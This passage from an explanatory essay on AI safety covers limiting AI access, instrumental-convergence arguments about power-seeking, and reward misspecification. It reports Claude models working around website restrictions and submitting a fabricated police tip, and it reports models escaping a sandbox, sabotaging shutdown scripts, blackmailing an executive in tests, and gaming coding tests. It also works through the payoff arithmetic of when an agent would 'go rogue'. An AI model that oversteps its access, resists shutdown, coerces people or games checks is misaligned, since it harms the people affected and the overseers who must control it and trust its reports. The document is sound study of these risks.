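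The principle is also easier to apply to a fixed task than to an open-ended one. Nobody can say in advance exactly which websites an AI research assistant will need, so whoever deploys it can either approve each one, which takes time, or allow them all.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic gave some of its models access to the open web for testing and for work inside the company. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how some of these Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

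The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. On 18 July, Anthropic had it invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form for public tips with a made-up eyewitness account, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*.

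Nothing came of the false tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that nobody forwarded it to the police, who later found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic describes the impact of all the cases it found as minimal and considers them much less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

The lack of harm seems to be due mainly to how little power a tip form gives its user. The form only delivers text, and someone else decides whether to believe it. MCAS, by contrast, moved the stabiliser directly, with nobody in between to reject a bad command. Good behaviour does not explain the lack of harm, because inventing a witness to a murder is serious, and neither does a lack of ability, because almost any current model can fill in a form.

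A tip that looked more convincing might have sent detectives after an innocent person. Submitting a form that dispatched an ambulance or cancelled someone's benefits would have been worse. It was also largely luck that the consequences did not depend on a quick response, because Anthropic did not tell the police about the tip until October, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it.

Anthropic traces most of the incidents to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The company is changing its training to reduce this propensity. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has also cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Restricting access did not require knowing why the model behaved as it did. Haiku 4.5 could probably have practised on copies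 of the web pages, so the principle of least privilege would have ruled out the live connection.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers also decide which users can use which of a model's abilities. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Fable is available to the general public and has strong safeguards against harmful use in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

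A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model for a way into the hospital's network. The team wants to find and fix the weakness. A refusal protects the hospital from the criminal but makes the model less useful to the team, and the text of a request often does not show who wrote it. Anthropic can judge the user as well as the request by vetting organisations in advance.

Fable has the same knowledge as Mythos, so the public's protection depends on the safeguards working every time. Anyone who gets around them gains abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted users. A limit on affordances works differently, because a clever prompt can't give a system a network connection it doesn't have.

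Safeguards against harmful requests also do little about a model's own goals. If training had given the underlying model an unwanted aim, both Fable and Mythos would have it, though filters that block hacking might stop some of Fable's attempts to pursue it. Versions with fewer safeguards also have to exist, at least for testers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it with its cyber safeguards off and its internet connection on.

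### Limiting power instead of capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make access central to a broader argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI, like electricity or the internet, as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

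*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans owe their power more to their tools than to their raw intelligence. With an aeroplane, a person today can cross an ocean in hours, which an equally clever person 10,000 years ago could not do. Similarly, an AI system could become much more capable without becoming much more powerful, provided that people did not give it the means. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore limit power and let capability grow, using controls familiar from other technologies, including least privilege, audits, monitoring and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

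Power in this sense is roughly what a system can achieve with its capabilities and access. The chess program has little power, however well it plays. MCAS had hardly any capability, but it had enough power to bring down an airliner once Boeing connected it to the stabiliser.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the main alternative, keeping advanced capabilities in a few hands. They argue that this concentrates power and creates single points of failure, so one leak or bad decision could undo the protection for everyone.

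Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), puts more weight on the world around the AI system. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They describe alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected part, to become central. Their forecast supports this, because if anyone can obtain a capable model, no single developer decides what all of its copies can reach, and whatever those copies might reach has to withstand them. The spam label on the Philadelphia tip is a small example of that kind of defence.

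### The pressure to widen access

Limiting an AI system's power is difficult partly because people buy these systems for what they can do, and every restriction makes them less useful. Stix and colleagues raise this problem about their own framework. They expect companies and governments to give AI wider access as it becomes more capable, even in high-stakes settings, to save money or keep up with rivals. A company that makes its agent ask for permission before every step may lose business to one that doesn't.

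Something like this is already happening in the United States. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of the country's critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. Success can have the same effect within a single company, as it did when Anthropic's staff came to rely on Mythos Preview.

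Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology much more slowly than inventors produce it. They analyse highly consequential tasks separately from the rest. Slow adoption would give people time to build controls, but the Carnegie paper suggests that some of the most consequential users are adopting AI before those controls are in place. How much this matters depends on what they let AI do. A utility that uses AI to draft maintenance reports gives it far less power than one that lets it switch the supply on and off.

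### Access that nobody granted

The other difficulty is that a capable system may not stay within the access that people meant it to have. Sometimes this is entirely due to human error. In the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a misconfigured test connected Claude models to the open internet after they had been told they had no connection. Better engineering can prevent such mistakes, which are a reason to limit access more carefully.

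A system that gets through a properly working barrier is a bigger problem for the argument. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions this incident among Anthropic's reasons for reviewing its own tests. The link-shortening trick was a much smaller example, in which Anthropic's model found a gap in the restrictions Anthropic had placed on a tool. Stix and colleagues add that future systems might persuade or compel people to grant them more access.

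A system's power depends partly on its capability, because limits on access hold only against systems that can't get around them. A barrier that contains one model may not contain its successor. Some barriers are harder to get around than others. A machine with no network hardware is harder to escape from than one whose software blocks the connection, and a payment is harder to obtain by persuasion if it needs a signature from someone who never communicates with the AI. These barriers also reduce the system's usefulness the most, so developers under pressure to widen access tend to weaken them first.

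Stix and colleagues expect the two difficulties to combine. They think that unless people manage them carefully, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Solving alignment would not make that state safe, because a system with the right goal can still malfunction, as MCAS did when it acted on a false reading. Stix and colleagues consider it implausible that society will avoid the state, so they fall back on preventing anything from setting off a disaster while it lasts. They propose several layers of defence, including tests designed for each deployment, constant monitoring and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly.

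## Whether almost any goal leads a capable system to seek power

An AI system with wide access may do no harm if its goals give it no reason to misuse that access. But one of the best-known arguments in AI safety is that almost any goal, even one that looks harmless, would give a sufficiently capable agent a reason to seek power as a means of achieving it. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. If the argument is right, people could predict the most dangerous part of a system's behaviour from its capability alone.

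### From a harmless goal to harmful means

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves from harm, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, four years later. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A capable agent tends to take the steps that it expects to advance its goal.
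2. Surviving, keeping the same goal and gaining resources would advance almost any goal that extends into the future.
3. A capable agent will therefore tend to pursue survival, resources and an unchanged goal, whatever its final goal is.
4. This can bring it into conflict with people, who may want to switch it off, correct its goal or use the same resources.
5. So an agent with a harmless goal may still do harm in pursuing it.

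*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot wins no games once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it to play draughts, since it would then win fewer chess games, and a reason to acquire more computing power, including other people's, since it would then win more. A narrow chess program has none of these reasons because it cannot represent an off switch or an owner, so the argument applies only to systems broad enough to make plans about the world around them.

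Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected systems to act on them unless something explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word misleading, because most people have good reason to file a tax return but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. The argument assumes only that the agent plans well, not that it feels an urge to survive.

Bostrom also qualifies the list. Software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, so keeping its goal may matter more to it than keeping itself running. An agent might even change its goal on purpose, for example to show potential partners that it will keep its side of a bargain.

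According to Bostrom, this way of predicting behaviour is more useful for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. A weak system might have good reason to avoid being switched off but never work that out.

### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supports this argument with a mathematical proof that assumes nothing human about the agent. The proof is a response to some critics, who suspect the argument's proponents of projecting human ambition onto machines.

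Turner and colleagues describe the agent's surroundings as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another and a reward for each state. The rewards represent the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They then compare actions by which is optimal for more of the possible goals.

Suppose an agent can finish in any of four end states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about which one it reaches. If its goal is a random ranking of the four, each state is equally likely to rank highest, so shutdown is best for one goal in four. With 100 reachable end states, shutdown would be best for one goal in 100.

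The proof works by swapping the values a goal assigns to different end states. If a goal ranks shutdown highest, exchanging the values of shutdown and another end state produces a goal that ranks the other state highest. In the four-state case, each goal that favours shutdown has three such counterparts, so goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour it three to one. The full theorem applies the same reasoning to whole regions of states. If the region one action leads to contains a relabelled copy of the region a second action leads to, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across all rearrangements of the rewards.

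Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average over possible goals of how well an agent could do from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the definition subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over goals. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

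If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because an agent there gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two end states has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. With four end states its power is 4/5, and with 100 it is about 0.99.

An agent with four end states therefore loses 0.3 on average by accepting shutdown, and one with 100 loses 0.49. The share of goals that favour shutdown falls 25-fold, but the average loss less than doubles. We can therefore infer little about how much an agent would sacrifice to avoid shutdown from the fact that nearly all goals favour avoiding it.

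A more capable agent can usually reach more states. For example, a system that can break into other computers can reach end states in which copies of it run elsewhere. This link to capability is an interpretation of the theorem and not part of the proof, because the theorem compares actions within a single fixed environment. The theorem also describes agents that always act optimally, which no trained system does. Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to trained systems for later work, and they made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

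### What random desires favour

Keeping options open is not quite the same as gaining power in the everyday sense. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow examines the difference by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Gallow represents those desires by assigning a random number to each way the world could turn out, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to satisfy Sia.

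In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, because for every desire that favours one, an equally likely desire favours the other. This is true even when the choice is between seizing a power station and watering a plant.

When there are more options, or several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results is worth an average of them, and averages tend to be middling. An action with one certain result may be worth a great deal or very little, so it is more likely to be the best option, and also the worst.
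- Sia leans towards keeping its desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose it can keep them and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping them gives Sia the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it only one. If the three outcomes are equally likely to be the best, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.
- Sia leans towards choices that lead to further choices. If it can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, it will probably wait on the first day, because no single prize is likely to beat all the later ones.

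Turner and colleagues essentially proved the preference for further choices, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible later choices, so if Sia settles on a complete plan at the start, it will probably play, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing it.

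This example depends on the safe option ending the game. Outside such games, an agent that survives generally has more choices ahead of it than one that is destroyed, so the two preferences will usually coincide. But Gallow is right that the link depends on the decision, and it is weaker still for the other items on Bostrom's list. If Sia improved its own intelligence, it might leave more to chance, because it can't predict what a smarter version of itself would choose. Getting rid of humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents create new decisions for it to make, and the outcome of the attempt would depend on how people responded.

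Gallow also objects to the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most people don't try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery. And a bias towards an action does not make the action likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely pick either.

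All of this assumes, as Bostrom's side does, that Sia's desires are random. Gallow thinks it is reasonable to doubt this, because a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than any of the countless other things it might have wanted.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger one is that agents will probably pursue power. The strongest is that they will probably pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Fears of an AI catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, but Thorstad argues that the usual arguments support only the weaker ones.

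Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Most agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one of them. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents care so little about people that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power.

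Thorstad makes three objections to the way Turner and colleagues use their theorem. First, showing that an AI system would resist being switched off does not show that it would try to disempower humanity, though it would be useful to know if the system were already trying. Second, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they do not argue for this at length. Third, an agent can improve its ability to achieve its goals and then use that ability to save whales.

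Another objection is that the theorem gives strange results when the set of states changes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. Adapting the small case above, suppose there are three ordinary end states and 97 in Dreamland. An agent with a random goal would then enter Dreamland 97% of the time. If this prediction is right, replacing shutdown with Dreamland is an easy fix for AI systems that resist shutdown. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see the 97 states as much the same, then counting states does not reliably predict behaviour, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support.

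Splitting one option into many changes the count without changing what anyone prefers. The small case with four end states has the same weakness, because its one-in-four figure depends on how someone divided the possible futures.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting the ways an agent's values could be swapped does not show how likely each result is. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values produces a person who prefers robbery, but does not show that the helper could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more swapped versions that favour crime without making crime more likely. Similarly, training does not pick an AI system's goals at random from all the possible rearrangements.

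Supporters of the argument can reply that training may go wrong, either because developers reward the wrong thing or because a system learns a goal that fits its training but not new situations. Thorstad accepts that both happen, but sees no example anywhere near severe enough to support the argument, and many of the examples involve very simple systems. Language models also understand instructions better than those systems did. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

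That answer is weak evidence about behaviour, since the Claude models that worked around website restrictions in 2026 could presumably have explained why they should not. But Thorstad's main point still holds, because working around a restriction to finish a task is very different from pursuing control over humanity.

### When options can be ranked by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original argument with a more general proof. Tarsney considers an agent whose values are unknown and which maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable to the agent, that no pattern of values is impossible, and that the agent values some outcomes more than others.

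In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. If one option lets an agent do everything that another allows and more, the agent is more likely to choose the wider option, but it may not, because the additions may be of no use to it. If the wider option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

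Survival gives an agent more options than destruction does, because a surviving agent could do nothing, which would have about the same effect as being destroyed, or it could do something else. Free information also adds options without removing any, since an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney considers the case for resources weaker, because it assumes that money or computing power helps with every possible aim.

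Real choices rarely look like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. The proof uses a choice that is easy to follow with ten possible outcomes:

- The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9.
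- The second option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

Suppose an agent can either rule out one of ten possible outcomes or make another one more likely. An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It prefers to make the good outcome more likely, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices, so predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing something about its goals.

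The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be worth more to such an agent, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is worth almost as much. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. The argument may be of relatively little use for prediction where many powerful agents keep one another in check.

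Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, or that aligning them will be hard. An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, and one agent's power then limits another's.

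### When seeking power pays

In a February 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways people did not intend. Carlsmith groups these conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions require a system that can make plans and choose between them, and whose behaviour follows from that planning. A language model, for example, might write a good business plan when asked without choosing its own words by planning. The system must also stick to its plans long enough to carry them out, and it must consider a plan that involves going rogue.

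The motivation conditions require the system to care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers for extra processing power. The period can be shorter if the agent can gain and use power faster.

Carlsmith thinks companies are likely to meet most of these conditions by building agents that can run long projects. The incentive condition is less certain. It requires the agent to prefer going rogue to its best alternative, which depends on how much it values the power, how much it objects to the steps needed to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved.

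Suppose an agent values successful power-seeking at 10 and failure at −5. The steps involved, such as lying, cost it 1 whether or not it succeeds, and obeying is worth 2. If its chance of success is p, going rogue is worth:

10p − 5(1 − p) − 1 = 15p − 6

This exceeds 2 only if p is greater than 8/15, or about 53%. With a 10% chance of success, going rogue is worth −4.5 and the agent obeys. With an 80% chance, it is worth 6 and the agent defects. Its goals are the same in both cases. If the deduction of 1 applied only when the agent succeeded, the break-even point would be 50%.

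The example shows that becoming more capable could make an obedient agent disobey, even if its values stay the same. It also shows that an agent may not seek power even when power would be useful to it, which was Gallow's point about the billionaire. At a 10% chance of success, power is still worth 10 to this agent, but the chance is too low to make pursuing it worthwhile.

### Tests of shutdown resistance and blackmail

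Researchers have tested language models for self-preservation by giving them a chance to avoid being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, had models solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, each model learned that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. The model could allow the shutdown or tamper with the shutdown script.

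The team ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. In the worst case, this happened in 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rate varied greatly by model and by the wording and position of the instruction.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind questioned an earlier version of the experiment. They suspected that the instructions left it unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Unclear instructions therefore explain some of the early results, but they are a less convincing explanation for models that resisted shutdown after being explicitly told not to.

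The results can fit Omohundro's argument even if the models did not value survival. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths is protecting itself as a means to a harmless goal. But if one clear sentence stops the behaviour, then the behaviour still depends heavily on the model's priorities, and the tendency is far from inevitable.

Anthropic tested a more harmful form of self-protection in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

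The main criticism is that the scenario steered the models toward blackmail. Anthropic had deliberately closed off the gentler options and placed the compromising information close to the threat, which may have led the models to treat it as a clue they were supposed to use. Anthropic acknowledged this. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. One would expect the opposite pattern if it had merely been playing along.

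The models in both experiments are now more than a year old, and neither experiment measures how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Both also made misbehaviour easy, because a model could disable the script with a simple command or send the threat in a single email. The tests therefore show little about what models do when misbehaviour might not succeed and failing would have serious consequences.

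### Where goals matter most for prediction

This table uses Carlsmith's framework to compare agents with different goals at the same level of capability. All of them value success at 10. Apart from the changes named, they have the same values as the agent in the example above.

| Agent | Break-even chance of success | At 10% | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 53% | Obeys | Defects | Defects |
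| More content (obeying is worth 5) | 73% | Obeys | Obeys | Defects |
| Less afraid of failure (failure is worth −1) | 36% | Obeys | Defects | Defects |
| Strongly inhibited (the steps cost 9) | None | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |

At a 10% chance of success, all four agents obey, so an observer could predict their behaviour without knowing their goals. At 60%, the prediction depends entirely on the goals. At 90%, three of the four defect, and the fourth obeys only because it has strong inhibitions.

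Carlsmith explains why even those inhibitions might not hold in an agent that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. It could ignore the possibility of failure, and it could probably find a route that its inhibitions did not rule out. If the strongly inhibited agent found a route with a penalty of 2 instead of 9, its break-even point would fall to 60%, and it would defect at 90%. Carlsmith adds that developers with good control over an agent's inhibitions might still block most of the routes.

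Goals therefore matter least for predicting whether the most capable agents will seek power, provided that those agents value what power could bring more than they value obeying. An agent that valued obeying at more than 9 would not defect even if it were certain to succeed. Goals still determine what an agent does with power once it has it, and Tarsney leaves open the possibility that well-aligned systems might use their power benignly.

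AI systems may never be able to take over so easily. Carlsmith finds such an easy takeover disturbingly plausible if capabilities advance extremely fast, but points out that the first superintelligent system would probably face many slightly weaker ones, some of them helping people monitor it. Its chance of success might then be neither very low nor very high, and in that range small differences in its goals change what it does.

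All four agents in the table behave the same way when the chance of success is 10%, so a record of obedience from a time when success was unlikely would not reveal those differences.

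## How a small error in the goal grows with capability

Nobody can write down everything that people want from an AI system, so developers train and test systems against a measurable stand-in, such as user ratings or the share of software tests that a program passes. Researchers call this stand-in a proxy. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy and the real aim, and reward hacking is when a system exploits that mismatch to score well.

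A slightly wrong proxy for a goal can work for a while. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of YouTube, where viewers' well-being was hard to measure, so engineers relied on measures such as watch time. A recommender can raise watch time at first by finding videos that people enjoy. After that, it can raise watch time further only with videos that people find hard to switch off. As a system optimizes the score more strongly, the score becomes a worse measure of the real aim. If more capable systems optimize more strongly, the same small error could do more damage, even if those systems never seek power.

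### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several things that compete for limited resources, but the AI system's goal includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. With starting values chosen for illustration, and assuming that nothing can fall below zero, the result looks like this:

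| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout, but the true value rises from 16 to 20 and then drops below 16, because the system reduces diversity and well-being as far as it can.

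The general theorem is more drastic. From any starting point, a system that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves people as badly off as one cares to specify. This holds whatever method the system uses, but it depends on several assumptions:

- More of each thing is always better, and limited resources force trade-offs between them.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
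- At least one of the omitted things can fall low enough to outweigh all the gains.
- The system continues until it can't improve its score, and nobody changes its goal.

In the table, the omitted things cannot fall below zero, so the loss is modest. Real systems also stop, and their owners change their goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can end up better off if the system leaves the omitted things as they are, or if people update its goal as they see results. But updating works only if people can react as fast as the system changes the world, and if the system does not stop them from intervening. A more capable system could make both conditions harder to meet.

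A goal can also include everything that matters and still give one thing slightly too much weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose score includes a small reward for a step on the way to its real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns the agent 1,000 points, but it then needs 100 moves to get back into position to reach it again. Reaching the goal repeatedly earns about 10 points a move. If waiting one step short of the goal gives 50 points a move, the agent will wait there forever.

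### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much a language model can be optimized for a flawed score before its answers get worse. The score came from a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences to supply the flawed score.

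One way to use such a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The team found that true quality, as judged by the large reward model, followed a simple curve:

true quality = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from those the model would ordinarily give. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how much the reward model's errors reduce quality as selection gets stronger.

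With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 and is back to zero, the level of the original model, at d = 10. Halving β moves the peak to d = 10 and doubles its height:

| d | True quality, β = 0.1 | True quality, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 |

A more accurate score therefore delays the decline but does not prevent it. These constants are only for easy arithmetic. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take roughly 200 billion answers, but Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall using up to 60,000, or a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, so the results beyond 1,000 tested its predictions. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score well, produced a different curve, d(α − β log d), that also rises and then falls.

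The curve shows the effect of optimizing harder for a score, but not that more capable models optimize harder. Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model began with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same d. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the formula might fail for models that can.

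*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning version of the curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the safe amount of pressure depends on the number of human comparisons behind the score. In their formula, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

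A bigger reward model doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Gao and colleagues found that larger ones were harder to over-optimise, but *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the reward model. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of attack than some with 3 to 8 billion.

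### More capable agents with the same flawed score

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of capability more directly. They wrote nine flawed scoring rules for agents in four simulations (road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-sugar control and an Atari game) and varied the size of the agents' neural networks. In some cases they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its information. With five of the nine rules, more capable agents got higher scores while doing worse on the real aim. With four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly once the agent was large enough.

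In the traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The real aim was to shorten the average journey time, but the score measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road. Suppose merging would slow all ten cars to 25 metres per second. If one car stays stationary and the other nine drive at 30, the average speed is 27, so the score is higher even though the passengers in the stationary car never arrive.

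Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of real aim. In the COVID simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did worse only because the real aim included avoiding the political damage of acting before the public could see the danger. In the blood-sugar simulation, the larger agent reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure for a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment.

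These were small networks trained from scratch on a single task. Coding agents based on language models show a more complicated pattern. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming projects, from a small text parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so the benchmark used the difference between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking. In one extreme case, an agent asked for a working program wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

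Stronger models had smaller gaps, contrary to what Pan's results might suggest, though even the strongest had some. The gap also grew with the length of the project. For every tenfold increase in the size of the code, the smallest gap among the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. The gap is an imperfect measure of gaming, because an agent that honestly tries to connect the features and fails will also have one. Stronger models may have smaller gaps partly because they are better at programming.

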